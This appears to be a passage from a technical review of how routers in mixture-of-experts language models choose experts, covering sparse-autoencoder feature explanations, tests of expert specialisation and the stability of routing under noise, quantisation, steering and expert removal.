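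Several features together predict routing much better than one. When Lasy and colleagues kept only a token's most active feature in layer 12, the score was 0.185, below the 0.22 from predicting every expert for every token. The score rose to 0.434 with 16 features, 0.632 with 32 and 0.730 with all 128.

They attribute the failure in layer 16 to poor reconstruction, since it has the highest reconstruction error of the five layers. The SAE with 64 active features reconstructs that layer even less well, missing 23.2% of the variance, and predicts its routing even less accurately, at 0.297. But reconstruction quality explains little about prediction in the other layers. Layer 4 has by far the smallest error but the second-lowest prediction score, and layer 20 has a larger error than layer 8 but the best score.

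One reason may be that the overall error is a poor measure of how well an SAE preserves the information the router uses. SAE training minimises the error over the whole vector, so it concentrates on directions with a lot of variance. Labzin and colleagues found that in OLMoE, the directions with the most variance recover only about two-thirds of the selected experts. An SAE could therefore reconstruct 95% of the variance and still lose small differences that determine which experts are selected. It could also miss 20% of the variance without changing the selection, if the missing part lies in directions that don't affect the router. Running the router on the reconstructed vector and counting how many of the original experts it still selects would measure the relevant error directly.

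The features also leave out the layer's own attention, because the SAEs describe the residual stream before the attention block. This could matter because Li and colleagues found that an attention block usually has its largest effect on the router in its own layer. If "river" first influences the vector for "bank" through layer 12's attention, no feature of "bank" in layer 12 can represent that influence. Lasy and colleagues use the same symbol for the residual stream before attention and for the router's input, so it is unclear whether the gradient in their contribution scores includes a feature's effect through the attention block. Olson and colleagues avoided the problem in DeepSeek-R1 by training their SAE on the router's input.

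### Testing the explanations

To test an explanation's accuracy, Lasy and colleagues gave it to a second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 new passages. In 15 of them, the router had selected the expert for at least one token, and those tokens were highlighted. In the other 85, the router had never selected the expert, and random tokens were highlighted. For each passage, the model judged whether any highlighted token fitted the explanation in context. As noted earlier, always answering "active" would score 0.26.

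The table compares RouterInterp with explanations based on other evidence. The "Strongest effects" method, from *The Expert Strikes Back*, describes the passages where an expert adds the longest vectors to the residual stream. The scores are averages over five layers of gpt-oss-20b and over the tested layers of OLMoE.

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
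| List of frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Strongest effects, summarised by a language model | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Frequent token pairs, summarised by a language model | 0.417 | – |
| Full passages, summarised by a language model | 0.417 | – |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Lasy and colleagues reported in their ICML conference abstract that RouterInterp improved on token lists by 57% on gpt-oss-20b, and in a later version of the paper they put the gain at about 65%. Having a language model summarise frequent token pairs, without SAE features, achieves about 60% of this gain. Adding the features raises the score from 0.417 to 0.492, an improvement of 18%.

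In gpt-oss-20b, the average precision and recall of RouterInterp's explanations (in the version with 64 active features) correspond to finding about 10 of the 15 active passages and wrongly accepting about 11 of the other 85. Explanations based on full passages found about 12 but wrongly accepted about 28, because they were too general. The features therefore help mainly by making the explanations more specific. An F1 near 0.5 still leaves much of the routing unexplained. The test may also be too easy, because passages that avoid an expert completely are probably unusual texts. An expert in gpt-oss-20b processes about an eighth of all tokens, so if tokens were independent, only about 1.4% of 32-token passages would contain none that went to it. An explanation could rule out such passages by describing the kind of text, without capturing why one token is routed differently from the next. A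 harder test would use unselected tokens from the same passages.

People also disagree somewhat about what counts as a fit. Two people judged 150 examples from 25 experts and agreed on 81% of them, while the language model agreed with people on 86%. Adjusted for chance, agreement between the two people was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. The language model is therefore about as reliable a judge as a person, but the explanations are often vague enough for careful readers to differ.

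In gpt-oss-20b, the layers whose features best predict routing do not have the best explanations. In the earlier table, the ranking of layers by prediction is almost the reverse of the ranking by explanation, and layer 20 is first for prediction and last for explanation. With 64 active features, the two rankings show little relation. Five layers are too few to establish a pattern, but a good prediction score does not guarantee a good explanation. The classifier uses every active feature and its exact strength, whereas the explanation describes 45 of them in prose. Features in later layers may also be harder to describe than those in early layers, many of which presumably correspond to particular tokens.

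### One domain or many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues use these features to choose between two accounts of what experts specialise in. Text contains many more fine-grained categories, such as anatomy, spices or C++ directives, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's categories are similar and together form a coherent domain such as medicine, while under the superposed specialisation hypothesis they are unrelated, like the injuries, brand names and diodes that expert 2 handles.

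They give two theoretical reasons to expect each expert to handle a collection of unrelated topics. The first is the pressure from load balancing on small batches, described at the start. The second is superposition. Two features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little risk of confusion, so an expert can store one operation for injuries and another for electronics and seldom use both at once. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, so their operations would interfere more if they shared an expert.

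To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took each expert's top 20 features and had a language model describe each one. They then sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters an expert's features fell into. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One coherent domain would give 1, they argue, and 20 features spread at random over 50 equal clusters would fall into

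$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

of them on average. The observed numbers lie about a third of the way from random towards a single cluster. Experts therefore specialise in features that are more alike than chance but far from uniform, and Lasy and colleagues say as much.

However, the domain hypothesis allows an expert's features to fall in several clusters. With 50 clusters, medicine could easily be split into anatomy, drugs and diseases, and an expert devoted to medicine would then have features in all three. Counting clusters also ignores that anatomy is closer to drugs than to electronics, which the average similarity between an expert's features would capture. The random figure is slightly too high if the clusters differ in size, and assigning each feature to only one expert may raise the observed numbers. If four experts share a domain with 40 strong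 features, each gets about ten and has to fill the rest of its top 20 from elsewhere. Shuffling the selected features among the experts and counting again would give a fairer baseline.

A bigger problem is that features from unrelated clusters can work together on the same token. Suppose a medical feature and a plural-noun feature each raise an expert's logit by 1. If the cut-off is 0.8, either feature is enough, and the expert processes an unrelated mixture of medical words and plural nouns. If the cut-off is 1.5, both are necessary, and the expert has one narrow speciality, plural nouns in medicine. The expert has the same two features from the same two clusters in both cases, so the count is the same.

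The improvement from 1 to 128 features per token is ambiguous in the same way. Lasy and colleagues read it as a sign that routing depends on many distinct concepts, as superposed specialisation would predict. But if any one of an expert's unrelated features were enough to select it, a token's most active feature should often be sufficient. The steady improvement fits a router that adds up many weak signals, which could all indicate the same domain. Checking which of an expert's features are active on the same tokens would distinguish the two cases.

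The written explanations are better evidence for unrelated collections, because some combine patterns that are unlikely to occur together. "Bruised" and "diode" are different tokens, and a sentence rarely contains both. Lasy and colleagues also mention an expert whose explanation combines C and C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs. They do not report how many experts have explanations like these.

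Their repeat of the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b covered about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile. In layers 4, 12 and 20, a subset's share of an expert's tokens was usually close to its share of all tokens, so most ratios between the two were close to 1. If experts divided the subsets between them, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be several times higher than 1. The experts that strongly favoured code or scientific papers were exceptions.

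This rules out experts specialising by Pile subset, but it doesn't favour unrelated collections over other possibilities. If each expert in a layer handled one part of speech, the ratios would be similarly even, though every expert would have a coherent speciality. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant domains could be syntactic or cut across the subsets.

They reply in a similar way to studies that seem to show domain experts, including Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that routing depends on language in early and late layers. An expert that often processes Spanish may do many other things, and Spanish may be a small part of its work on a broad mix of text. The reply is sound, because a property can predict an expert much better than the expert predicts the property. It also means that the two hypotheses differ in degree, over how much of an expert's work falls within its most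 important domain.

### Experts described by their strongest effects

Herbst, Wermter and Lee are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that most experts have one describable job, but that it is narrower than handling a subject such as biology. Their examples include an OLMoE expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical papers, and a Qwen3 expert that responds to the provinces and counties of Iran.

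They first trained probes in 12 models to recognise 58 concepts, such as adverbs, fractions and function calls, from a few neurons in one expert or one dense feed-forward network. A single neuron in the best expert was often nearly enough to recognise a concept, while dense models usually needed several. The difference was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE also did better than a dense model with seven times as many active parameters.

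The comparison favours MoE models because the router affects which tokens each expert is tested on. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept, but tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95 without any informative neuron. They then report the best expert for each concept, which may often be one that receives mostly tokens with that concept. Some of the neurons' apparent clarity could therefore come from the router. Rebalancing the two classes after routing would remove this problem.

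Their second argument is that language models can label experts accurately. They ran 2 million tokens through three models in 32-token passages. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the length of the vector the expert added to the residual stream, including its routing weight. A language model read 20 of the top 40 passages and wrote a short label for the expert. Another instance of the model used the label to distinguish ten of the remaining top passages from ten passages where other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B had one above 0.9.

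Those scores can't be compared with RouterInterp's 0.492 and 0.602. Always answering "active" scores 0.67 with ten positive and ten negative examples, but only 0.26 in RouterInterp's test. The scorers' instructions also differ, since RouterInterp's scorer must reject a passage that merely contains a matching token. The most important difference is in the positive examples. The top 40 passages are fewer than 0.1% of the 62,500 in the 2 million tokens, whereas an average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight. The high scores show that an expert's strongest effects have something in common, but they provide almost no information about what it does on most of the tokens it processes.

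Lasy and colleagues evaluated this labelling method with their own test, and it scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. The test is a fair measure of whether the labels explain routing, but a harsh one for labels that describe an expert's most powerful outputs.

Some of the failures that Herbst and colleagues analyse look like the mixtures that Lasy and colleagues predict. Herbst and colleagues label one OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". The other nine included the beginnings of ordinary words and parts of file paths and web addresses. In the test, the label matched no negative passages, but it matched only three of the ten positive ones.

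The two studies also differ in what their labels describe: one labels an expert by what it adds to the residual stream, the other by when the router selects it. Herbst and colleagues measured both for the LaTeX expert. They grouped the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and compared the expert with the average of its layer, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The tokens it received scored 0.065 and the tokens its output promoted scored 0.349. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" therefore fits its output much better than its input. An expert in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.176 for input and 0.130 for output. It received fragments of names, mostly Asian and African, and promoted a wide variety of other word fragments.

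A router can be selective about when it uses an expert even if the expert's input score is low, because the score counts only which tokens arrive and ignores their context. One expert in layer 14 receives mainly common words such as "and", "of" and "into", and its input score is only 0.102. But its strongest examples come from discussions of role-playing games, and it promotes terms such as "dungeon" and "raid". If the router sends it "and" more often in texts about games than elsewhere, the routing depends on context that vocabulary clusters cannot detect.

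### Few interventions so far

Neither study removes the proposed cause and checks whether the routing changes. Herbst and colleagues come closest to making a prediction about new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used the expert's label to write 20 short texts, each with a word that should activate the expert and a word that the expert should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the promoted word's logit. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on texts written for other experts.

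They describe the result as confirming the "true causal mechanics", which is too strong. An average OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% is about what unrelated text would produce. The texts that match the labels are more informative, because the router consistently selected the right experts for them. Even so, the experiment measures contributions to the output without removing any expert, and it doesn't identify which property of the text made the router choose an expert.

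Lasy and colleagues use RouterInterp to estimate what would happen without a feature, but they do not report deleting one from the running model and letting the router choose again. A simple test would be to subtract $z_f d_f$ from the residual stream before the attention block, rerun the layer, and check whether the router still chooses the expert. Deleting other active features whose vectors have the same length would provide a baseline. Until this is tested, a high contribution score is evidence that a feature supports an expert, but not proof that the router would have chosen differently without it.

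RouterInterp's text also describes an expert as a whole rather than explaining individual routing decisions. Knowing that expert 2 processes injuries, code, brand names and electronics does not tell a reader why the router chose it for a particular comma, since that token may not activate any of the 45 features behind the explanation. The contributions of the features active on that token would explain the choice better, as in the "diode" example, provided that the error and attention terms are small or reported alongside them.

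Researchers can also test the superposed specialisation hypothesis using the experts' outputs. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate dictionary of 512 features for each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model that selects eight experts per token. For each token, they used only the selected experts' dictionaries, which explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs. The share fell to 38.7% when they reassigned the dictionaries to different experts for every sequence. A version with the same number of features, but organised by the experts' rank, explained 48.1%.

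Knowing which expert ran therefore helps to describe its output. Part of this benefit is automatic, because each expert in this model can write to at most 704 of 2,816 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson suggest using separate dictionaries to test whether an expert's features are related. If the labels of an expert's 512 features formed many unrelated groups, that would support superposed specialisation without relying on the router's margins or on the exclusive assignment of features. They have not yet labelled the features or tested whether changing them alters the model's behaviour.

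## How stable routing is under paraphrase, noise and deliberate change

If a description of what a router responds to is correct, changing the property it describes should change the selected experts, and changing anything else should not. This is hard to test because the lowest-scoring expert in a top-k selection may score only slightly higher than the next one, so a rounding error can swap the two. A changed selection is evidence about what a router responds to only if the change is larger than those produced by meaningless disturbances.

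### How close experts are to the cut-off

The effect of a small disturbance depends on how many tokens have a tiny gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest logits. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximation for a similar contest, the one between a model's two most likely next tokens. Applied to the last place among the selected experts, it becomes

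$$\text{share of selections changed} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the gap and $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps near zero. The factor of one half appears because only a disturbance that narrows the gap can cause a swap. Suppose 10% of tokens have a gap below 0.01, which makes $\rho(0)$ about 10. An average disturbance of 0.01 then changes about 5% of selections. The formula assumes that disturbances are small, unrelated to the size of the gap and as likely to widen it as to narrow it.

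*MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) counted near-ties in small models with different numbers of experts. The router always selected a quarter of the experts, and models with more experts used smaller ones to keep the model size the same. Xin divided each gap by the spread of the token's logits and counted a result below 0.01 as a near-tie. For comparison, the third column gives the approximate share of near-ties for logits drawn independently from a bell curve. The last column compares two training runs that differed only in how they divided the work between processes.

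| Experts (selected) | Near-ties | Near-ties from random draws | Selections that differ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2) | 2.7% | 2% | 68% |
| 16 (4) | 6.6% | 5% | 94% |
| 32 (8) | 11.9% | 9% | 100% |
| 64 (16) | 23.3% | 18% | 100% |

Having more experts in the same range of scores would by itself produce most of these near-ties. The counts come from the first 32 of 1,221 training steps, when the routers had learned little, so they may differ in a fully trained model.

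Rounding errors change expert selections at these near-ties. Dividing the work differently among processes changes the order in which they add numbers, and this alters the last digits of the results. After eight training steps, Xin compared random pairs, each containing one selection that had changed and one that had not. The changed selection had the smaller gap in 97–100% of pairs.

The last column exaggerates the difference between selecting few experts and selecting many, because it counts a selection as different if even one expert changes. If each selected expert had an independent 90% chance of staying, a set of two would stay intact 81% of the time and a set of 16 only 19%.

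Large trained models also swap experts mostly near the cut-off. *EAC-MoE* (2025) examined DeepSeekMoE-16B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, after quantisation had cut its weights to two bits each, a severe reduction that saves memory. Of the experts that lost their places in the top 6, 95.9% still ranked in the top 16.

### Rewording a prompt

A paraphrase can change a router's input too much to count as a small disturbance in this sense. For example, replacing "tall" with "high" gives the first router a different embedding, and the change may be far larger than any gap at the cut-off. Paraphrasing also makes it unclear which tokens to compare. "How tall is the tower?" and "What is the tower's height?" share the word "tower", but "how" in the first question has no exact counterpart in the second.

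Comparing only the shared tokens leaves out the words that changed, where the routing probably changes most. Hayashi and colleagues could align only about a quarter of token positions, even between programs that answered the same prompt. Another option is to put both texts into a template and compare the routing at the last token, as Li and Zhou did for their embeddings, but this captures only what attention has carried to that position.

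Researchers can avoid aligning tokens between texts by comparing how often each text uses each expert. These averages can match even if every token changes experts. If "tall" goes to expert 1 and "tower" to expert 2 in one text, and the reverse happens in the other, the two texts use both experts equally often. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) similarly notes, in a proof about when top-k selections stay the same, that matching average use does not establish that individual tokens meet the condition.

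There is little evidence on how paraphrasing affects routing. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for experts involved in recalling a fact by asking the same question in many forms and comparing the runs. Expert activations varied less between English paraphrases than between translations, and comparing paraphrases identified far fewer relevant experts. The paper attributes this partly to the greater syntactic overlap between paraphrases. Routing based on token identity would also vary less between paraphrases, because they share many more tokens than translations do.

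Translation is therefore a stricter test of whether routing survives a change of wording. *RA-MoE* identified eight experts per layer associated with mathematics word problems in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, separately for English, Chinese and Spanish. The lowest Jaccard similarity between languages was 0.41, which means between four and five of the eight experts were shared, compared with 0.07 for random sets. But these experts received only about 18% of the routing weight in each language, compared with 12.5% if the model used all experts equally, so the overlap covers a small part of the routing.

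Comparisons like these need an upper reference point as well as a chance level. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) provides one by splitting one language's data in half and comparing the experts associated with each half. The two sets of experts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 between Spanish and French and 0.24 between English and Chinese. Using different texts in the same language therefore changes that language's overall profile very little. The same check for paraphrases would compare two sets of unrelated questions with similar wording.

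Prompt templates can make the routing of unrelated prompts look similar because the prompts share the template's tokens. Zhang found this effect in answers that began with identical text. A cleaner experiment would place each question in several templates and compare the routing of only the question's tokens. Since these tokens stay the same, any change in their routing would come from the template. The template would have to come before the question because tokens cannot attend to later ones.

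### Numerical noise

The same model can also choose different experts for the same text when it runs in different software. This matters in reinforcement learning, where developers often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference program SGLang, then ran the same text through the training program Megatron.

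About 10% of routing decisions differed, counting each token in each layer as one decision, and 94% of tokens had different experts in at least one of the 48 layers. If every decision independently had a 10% chance of changing, more than 99% of tokens would be affected, so the changes must cluster on certain tokens. Some tokens may have smaller gaps than others, and a swap in one layer also changes the input to later routers.

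Limited precision can turn a small gap between two experts' logits into an exact tie. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so logits of 2.001 and 2.006 both become 2. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) traced differences between CPU and GPU expert selections in Qwen3 to such ties.

Ma and colleagues address the mismatch with Rollout Routing Replay. It records the set $S$ of experts that the inference program selects for each token and makes the training program use the same set. The weights still come from the training program's own logits:

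$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S.$$

Training can therefore still adjust the router, but only through the experts that helped to generate the answer.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, measures the mismatch in the model's predictions. Replay reduced the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense Qwen3 model. It also made tokens with large differences in probability about ten times rarer. Different expert choices therefore caused about half of the original mismatch, and most of the amount by which it exceeded the dense model's.

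Such small differences can accumulate during reinforcement learning. In one setting, training without replay collapsed after 60 steps, and the best average score on four mathematics tests was 62.2. With replay, training ran for all 180 steps and the best score was 71.8. The benefit depends on the training algorithm. With another algorithm, training did not collapse without replay, and replay added only 2.2 points.

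Later work also varies in its use of replay. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. That model selects only one expert per token, so swapping the expert replaces the whole routed output. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework, enables replay in several of its recipes but not in its reference run for GLM-5.2. Replay can also introduce a mismatch, because the recorded choices become outdated as training changes the router. *PR2* (2026) tries to reduce this mismatch by predicting how the router will change.

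Quantisation disturbs routing more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a 4-bit version that kept the same router weights, so all changes in routing came from errors in the routers' inputs. On average across layers, the top-1 expert differed for 31% of tokens, and at least one of the eight selected experts differed for 87%. Some of the top-1 changes may only be swaps in rank among the selected experts.

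Changing which experts a router selects does not necessarily make predictions worse. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, found that 4-bit quantisation of OLMoE replaced an average of 0.53 of the eight selected experts. When they forced the full-precision model to use the quantised model's selections, this reproduced only 2.7% of the increase in prediction loss from quantisation. As a control, they replayed the full-precision model's own selections, which had no effect. In another test, keeping the routers at higher precision reduced the changes in routing by 20% but made the loss worse.

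Most of the experts replaced in Sakthivel and colleagues' experiment were probably near the cut-off, as in DeepSeekMoE, so the result shows that experts with low weights can often replace each other. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that the experts are substitutable instead of specialised, because the experiment does not show that any other expert could replace a token's highest-ranked one.

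This experiment and the one on replay in reinforcement learning measure different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. Both programs that Ma and colleagues compared used the same weights, so little besides routing could cause a mismatch. Quantisation also damages the weights, and that damage can have a larger effect than the changes in routing. The average loss can also hide changes that the KL divergence detects. If a swap raises the correct token's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 in one place and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.45 in another, the average loss barely changes.

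### Forcing a different route

Researchers can also change the routing of specific experts deliberately, instead of altering it with noise. Athmaram and colleagues describe SteerMoE, a method by Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) that compares expert use on paired prompts to find experts linked to a behaviour, then raises or lowers those experts' logits. One of the behaviours is faithfulness, here meaning that the model follows a supplied document instead of relying on what it learned in training. Fayyaz and colleagues found behaviour-linked experts in the middle layers.

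As with the forced colon paths described earlier, an effect on the output would not show why the router normally selects these experts. For example, if one prompt in each pair contains a document and the other does not, the prompts also differ in length and format, and the router may respond to either. Comparing relevant documents with irrelevant ones of the same length and format would help rule this out. Changing the routing can also change how often models refuse requests.

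The effect of an intervention depends on how much weight the added expert receives. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram and colleagues forced the experts associated with religious words into the selection at different strengths. These experts made religious words 3.45 times as likely as normal when they had about 55% of the routing weight, but had no detectable effect at about 27%. The lowest-ranked of eight selected experts can have at most 12.5% of the weight, which helps to explain why swapping experts at the cut-off often does little harm.

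Which experts are steered also matters. Under full-strength steering, the religion experts raised the probability of religious words 3.7 times as much as experts with similar usage, and 6.6 times as much as experts with similarly long outputs. But steering towards religion had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers think this may be because the model has shared experts and many small routed ones.

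A brief change to routing can have a lasting effect because later tokens can attend to the text it produced. In the experiment that forced colons in code onto the path for clock times, steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 9% to 21%. Steering the first four raised it to 60%, compared with 79% for steering every token. Random changes to routing can also affect the output. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding more noise to the routing pushed the originally most likely next token further down the ranking.

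### Comparing the chosen experts with alternatives

An altered route could also improve the prediction. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* by comparing each of the router's selections with 32 alternatives of the same size. They drew the alternatives at random from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, favouring those with higher logits. For each selection, they ran the rest of the model and measured the probability it gave to the next token in a correct solution to a difficult mathematics problem.

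The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It groups tokens by the average probability under the alternatives: above 90% for confident tokens, 50–90% for ambiguous ones and at most 50% for fragile ones.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Router's selection was best | Router's selection was in the top ten | Probability with router's selection | Probability with best selection |
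|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 80.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 26.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

Most tokens leave little room for improvement. For fragile tokens in a later layer of Qwen3, the best alternative raised the probability by 20 percentage points. The corresponding gains were 12 points in gpt-oss-20b, 21 in OLMoE and 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Within Qwen3, the gain was 11 points in the first layer and 13 in a middle one.

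Yoon and colleagues go too far in concluding that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens. On these tokens, the router's selection ranks first among the 33 compared less often than the 3% expected by chance, but it ranks in the top ten more often than the 30% expected by chance. A likely reason is that the random alternatives include lower-ranked experts, so their results vary more and include both the best and the worst.

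The comparison also relies on hindsight. Suppose "so" and "thus" are equally good continuations and the solution happens to contain "thus". Some of the 32 alternatives will favour "thus" and appear better, but the router had no information about which word the solution would use. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky choice of token can make the possible improvement look larger than it is.

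In their second experiment, they trained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. For tokens with a high loss, training favoured the experts in the best sampled alternative over those the router currently selected. The updated model then used ordinary top-k selection, so no selection had to be chosen after the fact. Training made both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b slightly more likely to solve competition mathematics problems for most of the attempt limits tested.

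The new router was still a linear map of the same kind of input, so this improvement shows that the residual stream contained some useful information that the original router did not use. The amount seems small, since in Yoon and colleagues' results, the probability of the next token in existing solutions, averaged over all three groups of tokens, rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%.

They attribute the missed opportunities to training, where the prediction loss evaluates only the experts that ran. Load balancing encourages the router to use other experts, but it doesn't show which of them would have helped a particular token. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training a model with feedback on alternative selections from the start.

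### Routing statistics and the effect of removing an expert

To shrink a model, developers often remove its least-used experts. This assumes that routing statistics show which experts matter. *From Observation to Intervention* tests that assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using four statistics: how often the model uses an expert, the expert's average routing weight when selected, and the size and variability of its activations. For each statistic, the researchers took 200 token positions in each of five layers per model. At each position, they removed the selected expert with the highest value and, in a separate run, the one with the lowest.

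None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model reliably predicted which removal would increase the loss more. Even an expert's routing weight for the particular token reliably predicted this only in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect was small. The average difference between the two removals there was 0.23 times the standard deviation of that difference.

The intervals around these estimates extend about 0.14 standard deviations either way, so small effects remain possible elsewhere. There may also have been little to predict, because OLMoE tolerates the removal of most of a layer's selected experts in every layer but the last, so removing any one expert will usually look harmless. Removing one expert in the last layer moved the residual stream 41 times as far as removing one in the first.

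Removing an expert can have a large effect in other settings. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak removed one expert while their small model processed "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This finding is compatible with the audit's because Ternovtsii and Bilak removed the most heavily weighted expert for the whole prompt and highlighted the largest effects, whereas the audit removed experts at individual positions and averaged the results.

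The audit separates what a router can distinguish from whether the model needs a particular expert. If one expert processes nearly all the digits in a text, that shows the router distinguishes digits. But the model may not need that expert to handle them, because other experts may be able to do the same work.

### Unstable decisions and stable averages

Near-ties between experts make individual routing decisions unreliable as evidence. Quantising OLMoE replaces, on average, about half an expert out of the eight selected in each decision. In Olson and colleagues' experiments, changing a word's sense had an effect of at most about that size in DeepSeek-R1, which also selects eight experts. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that one pair of sentences is not enough to reliably tell a response to meaning from numerical noise. Averaging over many pairs can separate the two, because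 noise affects same-sense and different-sense pairs alike.

To explain one decision, researchers need its routing margin and an estimate of how much the logits vary when nothing meaningful changes. If replacing "river" with "central" eliminates a large margin, that is good evidence that the router responds to the change. If the margin was smaller than the rounding error, the swap provides no such evidence, because rounding alone could explain the result.

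Descriptions of individual experts may be even less stable if the model is trained again. In Xin's 16-expert models, dividing the work differently among the experts changed 92% of selections by the end of training, but the final loss stayed within the range produced by different random seeds. When the change came 84% of the way through training, only 15% of selections differed. These models had at most 117 million parameters and trained on only 20 million tokens, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The results do show that equally good models can assign tokens to experts differently, even from identical starting weights. A finding that expert 2 processes diodes may therefore hold for only one training run. More general findings, such as that a layer's routing predicts part of speech, could hold across many runs, whichever experts carry the information.
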